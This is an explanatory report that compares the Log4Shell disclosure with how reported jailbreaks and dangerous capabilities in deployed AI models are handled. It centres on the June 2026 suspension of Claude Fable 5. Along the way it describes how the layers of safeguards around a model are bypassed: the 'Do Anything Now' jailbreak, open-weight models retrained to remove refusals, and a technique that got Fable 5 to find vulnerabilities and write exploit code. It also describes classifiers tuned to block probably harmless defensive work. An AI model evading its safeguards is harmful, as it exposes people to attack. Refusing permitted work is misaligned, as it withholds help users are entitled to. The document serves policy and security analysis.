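# Log4Shell as a precedent for disclosing and fixing jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities in deployed AI models

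## How software flaws are disclosed and how AI models are deployed

Log4j is a free software library that other programs use to record what they do. In December 2021 a serious flaw in it became public under the name Log4Shell, and organisations around the world began one of the largest emergency patching efforts on record. Companies that release AI models now receive similar reports, either that an outsider has found a way of prompting a model past its safeguards (a jailbreak) or that a model can do something that would seriously help a person cause large-scale harm (a dangerous capability). The software security field has decades of practice in handling such reports, but it developed that practice for programs that people install on their own machines, and many AI models reach their users quite differently.

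### A flaw from discovery to patch

Software flaws are usually handled through coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it, and the details become public once a fix exists or an agreed period ends. Suppose a researcher discovers that a malformed picture can make a popular image library run an attacker's code. If she publishes the finding immediately, attackers will learn of the flaw before defenders have a fix to install, but if she tells no one, someone less scrupulous may find it too. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated such cases since 1988 and describes the process in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

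CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* calls the researcher the finder, and also the reporter if she contacts the library's makers herself. The makers are the vendor, and anyone who runs the library and must install the fix is a deployer. If the vendor does not answer, or if the flaw affects many companies, she can bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The vendor checks that the report is accurate, ranks it against other work, and prepares a fix, which the reporter can confirm. A public advisory then describes the flaw and the remedy, and deployers install the fix.

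The parties keep the flaw secret under an embargo while the vendor works on a fix. No universal rule sets the embargo's length, but CERT/CC has its own deadline of 45 days, according to *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide for researchers. Embargoes sometimes fail. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists familiar problems, including flaws that become public before the vendor intended and flaws that affect downstream vendors nobody has identified. Libraries are especially prone to the second problem because other companies build them into products without telling the libraries' makers.

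Disclosure continues after the advisory is published. According to CERT/CC, it ends with the deployment of patches or mitigations. Before that deployment, the advisory can also help attackers, since a skilled person can sometimes develop a working attack by studying a published patch.

Deployers can respond to a flaw in two ways. A patch is a changed version of the software that removes the flaw from every copy where someone installs it. A compensating measure makes the flaw harder to exploit without removing it. In the example, the patched library would handle the malformed picture safely. A compensating measure would be a filter that discards suspicious pictures before they reach the old library, which would help as long as no attacker finds a picture that gets past it.

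### Names and scores

Thousands of organisations may need to act on the same software flaw, so they need a common way to identify it. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which dates from 1999, gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2004-2761, where the first number is a year. The MITRE corporation maintains the programme with sponsorship from the US Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, according to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

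Numbering authorities assign the identifiers, and many are vendors that number flaws in their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the authority closest to the product gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If it declines, or does not respond within 72 hours about a flaw that is already public, a higher body in the programme must decide whether the flaw is real and, if so, have another authority number it. Products that are vulnerable because they share the same code share one identifier, so a flaw in a library like Log4j has the same identifier in every product that includes the vulnerable code.

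A CVE record establishes that a flaw exists, but not how urgent it is. An organisation still has to work out whether to deal with it first, as Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out at a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July.

Flaws are usually scored from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the non-profit organisation FIRST owns. In the current version, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and those from 9.0 are critical. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS measures severity and is "not a measure of risk". NVD supplies only the base score, which reflects the flaw's innate characteristics. Separate metrics cover how the threat changes over time and how the flaw affects a particular organisation. A flaw scored 9.8 on a machine that no outsider can reach may therefore be less urgent than one scored 6.0 on a public web server. If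 a vendor withholds all details, NVD assumes the worst and gives the flaw a 10.

### What a deployed model consists of

A deployed AI model reaches users with several layers around it. Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, is a clear example.

The core of a deployed AI model is its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Refusal training is further training that changes the weights so that the model tends to decline requests the developer considers dangerous. The system prompt is text that the developer, or a company building on the model, places before the user's words to set the model's role and rules. It need not be secret, and Anthropic publishes its own.

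Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the model's weights, that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that at launch, when a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a rival model, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Account controls determine who may use the model and on what terms. Monitoring is the review of past use, and Anthropic began requiring that traffic on its most capable models be kept for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

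None of these layers is reliable alone. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. Developers therefore combine the layers, an approach known as defence in depth, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others.

The other product Anthropic launched that day shows how much of a model's safety lies outside its weights. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and at launch only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it. Anthropic gave the two products different names because their safeguards differ.

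Fable 5 is a hosted model, meaning that it runs on servers its developer or a cloud partner controls and users reach it over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights for anyone to download and run, so most of the layers no longer apply.

| Part | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay on servers the developer or a partner controls | The user holds the file |
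| Refusal training | Works as the developer left it | Arrives inside the weights; further training can undo it |
| System prompt | The developer or its business customer sets it | The user writes it, changes it or leaves it out |
| Safety classifiers | Check traffic; the developer can retrain them | Absent unless the user chooses to run them |
| Account controls | The developer can limit or cut off access | None |
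| Monitoring | The developer can review use | The developer has no direct view |

Some developers publish safety tools alongside the weights. These can help a company that wants a well-behaved product, but, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out, anyone with access to the model can trivially switch them off. That leaves refusal training as the only safeguard in the table that stays with the model after download, and users may be able to remove it too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safeguards of this kind are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and people have published thousands of open-weight text models trained specifically to disable them.

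According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its model can still monitor usage, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model after release. The developer loses these powers over any copy that someone downloads. The holder can retrain the copy, shrink it to run on cheaper machines, connect it to tools and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone, and OpenAI cannot take the release back.

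After that, developers can still inspect altered versions that people post publicly, or infer likely misuse from abuse of their own hosted models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends both but concedes that they do not close the gap.

### Bug, jailbreak, dangerous capability, incident

News reports, and sometimes official statements, conflate four things that call for different responses. The most careful attempt at common terms comes from Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *FLARE-AI*, a proposed system for reporting problems in AI products. They compared 12 existing reporting systems, consulted 49 experts, and found that the systems differed on what counts as reportable.

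Their broadest term is flaw, which they define as "conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy", where the policy concerns safety, security or other unwanted effects of the system. A hazard is "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". A vulnerability is defined the same way, but safety engineers tend to say "hazard" and software security staff "vulnerability". An incident is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy.

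A software bug in an AI product is a fault in the code around the model. For example, some programs for loading weights will run malicious code that an attacker has hidden in the weights file. The model is not involved, and the fix is a corrected program or a safer file format. Under *FLARE-AI*'s definitions, the bug is both a flaw and a vulnerability, as it would be in any other software.

A jailbreak is also a flaw and a vulnerability, although it leaves the code working as written. The best-known early example is "Do Anything Now", a passage of text that users of the first ChatGPT could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, classifies it as universal because the same text worked across unrelated subjects. Most jailbreaks work for only one or a few requests.

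A dangerous capability is something the model can do whether or not anyone has bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. The model outperformed specialised protein models without being trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The term "hazard" fits this case best. Whether the capability is also a flaw depends on the developer's policy, which here varies by user. Anthropic planned to offer the model's biology capabilities to selected researchers and block them for everyone else.

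In an incident, harm has already happened. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, mention bad mental health advice and nonconsensual intimate images, neither of which requires a bug or a jailbreak. The *FLARE-AI* definition is a little loose, because a researcher who jailbreaks a model in a test has arguably caused a breach of policy and therefore an incident. The system's own form is stricter, with a question about whether the flaw has already caused harm to people, rights, property or infrastructure.

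That form also asks whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. A bug in a file loader and a jailbreak would usually get the same answers, no to the earlier question and yes to this one, but the CVE system treats them very differently. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to security flaws in its products but excludes jailbreaks from that policy and sends them to a separate channel. The CVE rules partly support this exclusion. They advise against counting a bypass of "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, and that phrase fairly describes a safety classifier. Under the same rules, a product's use of AI cannot by itself determine whether a flaw gets a number.

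NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE identifiers exist to track discrete weaknesses that someone can fix. In this view, a jailbroken model is applying its parameters as trained, so the failure belongs to the application that let the prompt through. NVIDIA allows one narrow exception, for a model whose training data someone has tampered with to plant a hidden behaviour, because the altered weights are a specific file that people can track. The argument is persuasive when a company builds a product around a model and can filter its inputs. It is much less persuasive when an attacker downloads the weights, because the attacker then writes the application.

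### What a model update changes

When a deployer installs a patch from the image library's maintainers, the patch removes the flaw from the deployer's own copy. The fix stays in place even if the maintainers go out of business.

The vendor and deployer of a hosted model are the same company or close partners, and users have no copy of the model to change. In August 2026, Anthropic announced an update to Fable 5 that cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Users had nothing to install. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes rewriting the rules for what the classifier should block, producing new training data from them, and retraining the classifier, not Fable 5. This update loosened a safeguard, but the same method can tighten one, as Anthropic had done in June after a reported jailbreak, according to its *Redeploying Fable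 5* (2026).

In software security terms, a retrained classifier is a compensating measure rather than a fix, because it filters traffic to a model that can still do whatever it could do before. The distinction may not matter much in practice for a hosted model, since all the traffic has to pass through the classifier. A downloaded copy runs without the classifier, so updating the classifier has no effect on it.

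The developer of an open-weight model can retrain the weights and publish a new version, but the old file still works. Old versions of Log4j also still work, and people are still downloading vulnerable ones years after the fix. Someone who runs a vulnerable server is usually the most likely victim of the flaw and so has a strong reason to install the patch, whereas someone who keeps a model because it will help with an attack has a strong reason to refuse the update. Whether a model update can work as a patch therefore depends on which part of the system it changes, who holds the copy, and whether that person wants the fix.

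## The Log4Shell disclosure and emergency response

Although a patch could remove Log4Shell and most people running vulnerable copies of Log4j had reason to want it, the response was exhausting and incomplete. The most thorough account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The US government created the Board in February 2022 to investigate major security failures, and Log4Shell was its first case. The Board's 15 members, from government and industry, gathered evidence from nearly 80 organisations and individuals, who all took part voluntarily.

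### How a log message could run an attacker's code

When someone fails to sign in, a web server that uses Log4j might add a line to its log that includes the username the person typed. An administrator sets the line's format with a template. Some placeholders in the template stand for parts of the log entry, such as the date or the message. Others, called lookups, make Log4j fetch a value from somewhere else, such as the name of the account the program runs under.

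In *What if Log4Shell were to happen today?*, Piotr Karwasz, who began contributing to Log4j shortly after the crisis and now chairs the project that maintains it, traces the flaw to the order in which Log4j filled in these placeholders. Log4j inserted the message and then resolved every lookup in the finished line, including any that an outsider had typed into the username box. It should have resolved the administrator's lookups before inserting the message.

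One kind of lookup used the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), a part of Java that can retrieve data and program components from other machines. An outsider could type a lookup that pointed to their own server. Log4j would contact the server, and Java would load and run the code that came back. Any text a program logged could carry the attack, and GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet* gives search boxes and Minecraft chat messages as examples. The attacker didn't need an account on the target system or a mistake by a user.

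A member of the open-source community had proposed the feature eight years earlier, in July 2013, and supplied the code, which Log4j's volunteer maintainers reviewed and accepted. In November 2014 someone reported the order in which Log4j resolved lookups, but the maintainers classified it as a feature and added a setting to turn it off. In his FOSDEM talk *What if Log4Shell were to happen today* (2025), Karwasz attributes that choice to the project's commitment to keeping existing users' systems working. At the Black Hat security conference in 2016, two researchers demonstrated ways to run an attacker's code through JNDI lookups.

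The Board concluded that a focused review by someone who understood the risks of JNDI could have caught the flaw in 2013, but that the volunteers had no such help. But Christian Grobmeier, one of the maintainers, doubted that more funding would necessarily have helped them catch it, according to The Record's *The Apache Log4j team talks about the Log4Shell patching process*. He later told GitHub that better security training might have prevented the flaw, although the article quoting him promotes GitHub's own training programme.

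The flaw became well known because Log4j was so widely used. Developers downloaded the library 28.6 million times between August and November 2021, and almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on it by mid-December. It was also inside commercial products whose buyers did not know it was there. The Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j, had no list of users. The foundation's *Apache Log4j CVEs* states that any figure for the number of affected systems would be speculation and "most likely wrong by a wide margin".

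### From private report to public release

On November 24, 2021, Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, reported the flaw to Apache by email. He described the problem, pointed to the vulnerable code and included a working demonstration. The maintainers discussed the report that day and quickly recognised that it was serious. The next day was Thanksgiving in the United States, where many of them lived, and they requested a CVE number on November 26.

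Apache judged an embargo impractical because so many people used Log4j, and decided to produce a patch as quickly as possible. It did not announce the flaw in the meantime. The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Project Security for Committers* tells projects to say nothing in public about a flaw until the formal announcement, even in the notes attached to a code change, and an earlier version contained the same rule. But Apache projects write their code in public, so anyone watching the project could read the fix as the maintainers developed it, while defenders still had no warning.

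The maintainers began reviewing code for the fix on November 29, through two public pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers can inspect and discuss. The title of the second mentioned restricting JNDI, so an alert reader could have known where to look. The maintainers merged the fix into Log4j's code on December 5 and tagged a release candidate, a version for final checking, on December 6. Apache projects normally vote for 72 hours before publishing a release, and the vote on this one opened on December 7.

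On December 9, Chen wrote again to warn Apache that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat. BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, had posted a partly redacted screenshot of a working exploit there. Reports of attacks then began to appear on Twitter. The maintainers had found a problem with their release candidate, so they prepared a second one and cut the vote to seven hours. The Board dates the resulting version, 2.15.0, to December 10. Karwasz gives December 9, probably because of the time difference between Europe and the United States. The flaw's CVE entry became public on December 10, and analysts at the National Vulnerability Database gave it the maximum severity score of 10.

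Attackers may have known about the flaw before then, but there is little evidence that they did. A technology company observed the earliest known exploitation over two days, beginning on December 1. The company thought the activity was consistent with someone testing Chen's demonstration, so it may not have been an attack. The Board searched classified and unclassified government information and industry data, and found no other use of the exploit before December 9.

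How BoundaryX learned of the flaw is also uncertain. Its post analysed the release candidate, and the Board considered it a reasonable hypothesis that the company, or someone connected with it, had discovered the flaw by reading the public fix. BoundaryX did not answer the Board's questions, and the Board could not verify this. The patch had been visible for nine days by December 9, when, according to Karwasz, users noticed that it solved a security problem.

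Despite this uncertainty, the Board recommended that developers treat a publicly visible security fix as disclosure and publish an advisory at the same time. However, in its current guidance, the Apache Software Foundation still generally recommends that projects fix flaws through the public process while obscuring the purpose of the change, ideally by combining it with a general clean-up. It acknowledges that outsiders may still work out the purpose. It allows projects to prepare a fix entirely in private in rare cases, and permits a shorter public vote in an emergency like Log4Shell.

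In the FOSDEM recording, Karwasz regrets that the team published the patch on November 30 and explains that the maintainers had not known they could ask Apache for a private repository. With one, he thinks they could cut the time from report to release from 15 days to seven, and the time that the patch is publicly visible from nine days to one. His plan shortens attackers' head start by keeping the fix private for longer. The Board's recommendation shortens it by alerting defenders earlier, but defenders who receive an advisory before a release can only use compensating measures.

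Some of the delay came from the release process rather than secrecy. In 2021 the maintainers built releases on their own computers, and a full build took hours, according to Karwasz in *Lessons from Log4Shell*. Only a few people understood the process, and a failure near the end meant starting again. A full build now takes about 30 minutes, although two people still do most of the project's work.

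### Why one fix was not enough

Version 2.15.0 blocked the main method of attack. It no longer resolved lookups inside log messages by default, and it stopped JNDI from contacting other machines through LDAP, a protocol for querying directory servers. Apache released three more versions before the end of December.

The first of them, 2.16.0, released on December 13, completed the repair by removing support for lookups in messages and turning JNDI off by default. Version 2.15.0 was still vulnerable where administrators had changed the standard template so that each log line included other information about a request, such as a login name, through a lookup. If an attacker controlled that information, Log4j could still resolve a malicious lookup hidden in it. Apache initially described this flaw as a way to crash a program, but it later proved to let attackers run code in some environments too,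 and Bitnami's *Security Notices* records that its severity score rose from 3.7 to 9.0. A configuration setting that many organisations had used as a stopgap against the original flaw gave no protection against this one.

Version 2.17.0 followed on December 17 and fixed a flaw in which a lookup that referred to itself made Log4j recurse until the program crashed. An attacker could not use the flaw to run code, and it affected only systems with non-standard templates. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security* page scores the flaw 5.9. The new version also removed LDAP from Log4j's JNDI connections, according to the foundation's *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities*.

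The last of the series, 2.17.1, came out on December 28. It fixed a flaw that let an attacker who could already edit Log4j's configuration file use a database setting there to run code through JNDI. Few attackers have that access, and the flaw scored 6.6. Apache's current security page lists 2.17.0 as the fix, but the Board and an earlier version of the page both list 2.17.1.

Haste explains only part of this sequence. Once Log4Shell was famous, many people began to read Log4j's code for the first time, and Grobmeier told The Record that a number of the later fixes were unrelated to the original flaw. People also began to look at Log4j 1, an older version that Apache had stopped supporting in 2015. It had a related weakness in some configurations, and Apache's main advice was to move to Log4j 2. Grobmeier was disappointed that so many people still used the old version, and found it a distraction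 from the emergency.

Karwasz says that, after repeated repairs, severely limiting JNDI finally solved the problem. In a similar crisis, he would prepare a patch that removes the dangerous feature and release it unless someone produced a better one within days. The maintainers could do this because the fault lay in a feature they could identify and switch off, whereas a jailbreak can seldom be traced to such a specific part of a model.

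Each new version meant more work for the people installing the patches. December 10 was a Friday, so a team that spent the weekend moving its systems to 2.15.0 learned on Monday that it should move them to 2.16.0. The Board found that the extra flaws caused confusion and "patching fatigue". Organisations had to keep working out which version they needed as the advice changed.

### Finding and protecting vulnerable systems

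One technology company saw a surge in scanning for vulnerable systems less than two hours after the flaw became public. Five days after disclosure, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare was recording 400 exploitation attempts per second.

These figures overstate the number of attackers because security companies and researchers were also scanning the internet, and their traffic was hard to distinguish from an attack. Akamai, another internet infrastructure company, estimated that known malicious actors were responsible for about 57% of the exploitation activity it observed in the first week. Criminals used the flaw to install ransomware and programs that mine cryptocurrency, and the security company Check Point observed government-backed groups exploiting it.

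Defenders first had to find Log4j, which was often nested several layers deep in a finished product, where ordinary scanning tools could miss it. A software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program, should in theory make the search easy. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used such lists, and none reported using them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The lists often lacked version numbers and varied too much for software to read.

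Even an organisation that found Log4j inside a product it had bought usually had to wait for the seller to release an update. In a statement on December 11, Jen Easterly, the director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warned that users would be "reliant on their vendors" and urged those vendors to identify and patch their affected products immediately (CISA, 2021).

Where no patch was available, or nobody could install it quickly, organisations used compensating measures:

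- They set web application firewalls, which inspect incoming traffic, to block requests that looked like attacks.
- They blocked outgoing connections from vulnerable servers, so that Log4j could not fetch an attacker's code.
- They deleted the file that contained the JNDI lookup code.
- They altered or disabled the vulnerable code, sometimes while the program was still running.
- They disconnected machines until they could update them.

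The firewalls could stop only the attacks they could detect, and people were soon sharing disguised versions on Twitter. Blocking outgoing connections was less vulnerable to disguised attacks because it did not depend on detecting the malicious text. Deleting the file was close to a real patch because it removed the dangerous code from that copy. The Board found that such measures helped in the short term, but many left the underlying flaw in place, and some organisations had to redo the work when the guidance changed.

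CISA coordinated much of the US response. It published an alert on December 10 and, three days later, opened a public list of affected products with advice on fixing each one. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont and the Dutch national cybersecurity centre helped set up the list, and many other researchers added to it. CISA also created shared chat channels with technology companies and received 17 threat analyses from industry partners days before the partners published them.

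On December 17, CISA issued an emergency directive, *ED 22-02* (2021), to civilian federal agencies. The agencies had until 5 p.m. on December 23 to identify all their software that accepted data from the internet and check it against the shared list, according to FCW's *CISA issues emergency directive to patch Log4j flaw* (2021). They also had to patch vulnerable internet-facing devices immediately where a patch existed, or take one of CISA's recommended protective measures. CISA's *Emergency Directive 22-02* guidance treated these measures as temporary and described updating as the best long-term option.

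In January 2022, CISA told Federal News Network that agencies had dealt with thousands of vulnerable systems connected to the internet, and that it knew of no compromised agencies. It soon clarified to MeriTalk that some large agencies had not finished. A CISA official said in SC Media's *CISA sees low levels of Log4j exploitation against agencies and critical infrastructure* that internal systems and custom software would take even longer. CISA later closed the emergency directive and moved its requirements into a standing order on flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

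CISA had no comparable power over private companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, warned in January that it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from Log4j. Anecdotal reports to the Board suggested that this threat prompted a lot of protective work. The Board recommended that other regulators use their legal powers to enforce CISA's advice.

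Organisations also had more advice than they could use. Many people first heard about Log4Shell on Twitter, where practical tips and attack techniques circulated before official guidance appeared. Security companies, government agencies and the press then issued many alerts, often with different instructions. To decide what to do first, some teams fell back on severity scores, which do not measure an organisation's own risk.

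The best-known figure for the effort involved comes from one US cabinet department, which reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, roughly a year of full-time work for 16 people. The Board did not estimate a total, but many organisations told it that the work had disrupted their operations. The work also delayed other tasks, including fixes for other security flaws, and contributed to burnout among security staff. Grobmeier told GitHub that some of Log4j's maintainers stopped sleeping.

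### The Board's verdict

Apache's president, David Nalley (2022), defended the maintainers before a US Senate committee in *Responding to and Learning from the Log4Shell Vulnerability*. He said that they had acted quickly, followed established practice, and released the full solution about two weeks after the report. Calling version 2.15.0 the full solution is generous, because it needed another fix within days.

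The Board agreed with much of his defence. It found that Chen had followed a sound disclosure process, Apache had recognised the flaw's seriousness and produced upgrades, and companies and governments had quickly supplied useful guidance and tools. It was concerned by reports that China had punished Alibaba for telling Apache about the flaw before telling the state, but could not confirm the reason for any sanction.

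The Board mostly criticised conditions that existed before Chen's report. The organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j and had the staff and procedures to act. Few organisations could do this at the necessary speed. The Board also thought it unreasonable to expect volunteers to secure such widely used software without money and expert help. By July 2022 many organisations had still not finished patching, and the Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

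The Board was not entirely independent of the response it was judging, because about half its members were senior government officials, including one from CISA, and others worked for companies that sell security services. Its praise for CISA therefore deserves some caution, though the Board also recorded complaints that unofficial sources had sometimes published information faster than the government. It acknowledged that it had not reached sectors such as medical devices and home networking equipment, and that organisations outside the United States might have had different experiences.

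The Board found that attackers had exploited Log4Shell less than many experts had predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. It did not have the data to show that the emergency response was the reason. Many organisations did not record whether attackers had used this flaw against them, and widespread scanning by researchers made real attacks harder to identify. Victims were also generally not required to report attacks. Congress had passed a law in March 2022 requiring critical infrastructure operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but CISA had not yet written the rules to put it into effect.

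## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak

In June 2026, news that researchers had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 led the US government to restrict the model three days after its release. This is the closest thing to Log4Shell that an AI developer has faced. Anthropic controlled the model centrally, so it could withdraw the model from every user in one evening, but the argument over whether the jailbreak was serious lasted much longer.

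### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, alongside the less restricted Mythos 5. It had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a similar source as saying that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side. An administration official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had said at launch that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

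Researchers at Amazon then tested the new model's safeguards and found a way past them. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what it had found, although Fortune (2026) had reported a few days earlier that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic.

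Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about the jailbreak on Thursday, June 11. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that he raised it during a scheduled call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the most advanced models, including those from other companies. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) instead reports that Amazon was responding to a government request for feedback. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

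Senior officials met on Friday morning. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof". An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called the company at about 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that the caller did not explain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with officials that day. He argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a jailbreak that removed all the model's guardrails, but he did not persuade them.

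At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a government licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

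Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to Reuters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. It also questions whether the Commerce Department had the authority to issue the order, because users of a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal basis plausible but agrees that it is far from clear whether remote use counts as an export. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

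### How the models returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by the following Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. A legal technology company sued over the order on June 23.

Fable 5 returned on July 1, according to Anthropic's chronology. Some web pages wrongly give the date as June 18. Herrera and Nolan reported that evening that the models were still offline, and an Anthropic executive in Seoul had said only that the company was confident they would be back within days. CNAS still described Fable 5 as unavailable on June 26.

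Mythos 5 came back first, on June 26, when the Commerce Department let about 100 organisations use it again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to have access, in a letter quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Although Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, its main protection is the short list of people who may use it, and a jailbreak of Fable 5's classifiers does not affect that list.

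The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier to block the reported technique. It had also agreed to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

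The order affected other companies too. According to Nextgov, OpenAI said on June 26 that it would at first limit access to three of its GPT-5.6 models after talking to officials. But the company did not want government reviews of access to become the long-term norm, Nextgov reported.

### What the bypass produced

According to Anthropic's June 30 account, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities and did not mention exploit code.

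Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has served on the Cyber Safety Review Board, gives the most detailed outside description. Anthropic privately showed her Amazon's report and asked for her opinion, and she appears to be the only independent expert who has read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They then needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing patches. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and denies that it was a bypass.

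Her test scripts may be the same as Anthropic's exploit code. One way to check that a patch works is to try the attack, so an attacker can learn how to carry it out from a script written for a defender. A safety classifier has to allow or block a request for such a script without information about who is asking.

Anthropic calls the reported behaviour a borderline case. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through, and it says the technique let through only requests of that probably harmless kind. By that account, the technique was still a jailbreak, because it got past a safeguard that Anthropic had intended to hold. Moussouris is more persuasive when she argues that the safeguard should never have covered this kind of work.

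Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models to find out how much the technique added. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. The eight models that Anthropic names in the exploit test, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could all produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had said in its earlier statement that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any bypass.

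Kimi K2.7 is the most important model on the list because its weights are public. Attackers could have used it for these tasks throughout the 18 days, and no order to an American company could have prevented that. If the results are right, the suspension did very little to keep attackers from getting help with the reported tasks.

However, Anthropic ran the tests itself, and its announcement does not give the number of attempts or the success rates. The tasks also seem to have been fairly easy, because some of the flaws were publicly known, so a model may have found them partly from descriptions in its training data, and the researchers had planted the others to be found. Equal results on such code are weak evidence of how the models would compare on harder targets, where Anthropic says that Mythos 5 outperforms every other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The comparison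 therefore supports the claim that Amazon's findings were minor, but it cannot show what a determined attacker could have obtained by developing the same technique further.

### The dispute over the order

David Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly the administration's AI czar, set out the government's case on X the day after the shutdown. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. Sacks said officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" when Amodei refused. Sacks said he believed this account was true after talking with people inside and outside government, so at least some of it was second-hand.

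Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that other officials said the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. That would be far more serious than anything Anthropic or Moussouris describes, and the article offers no evidence for it.

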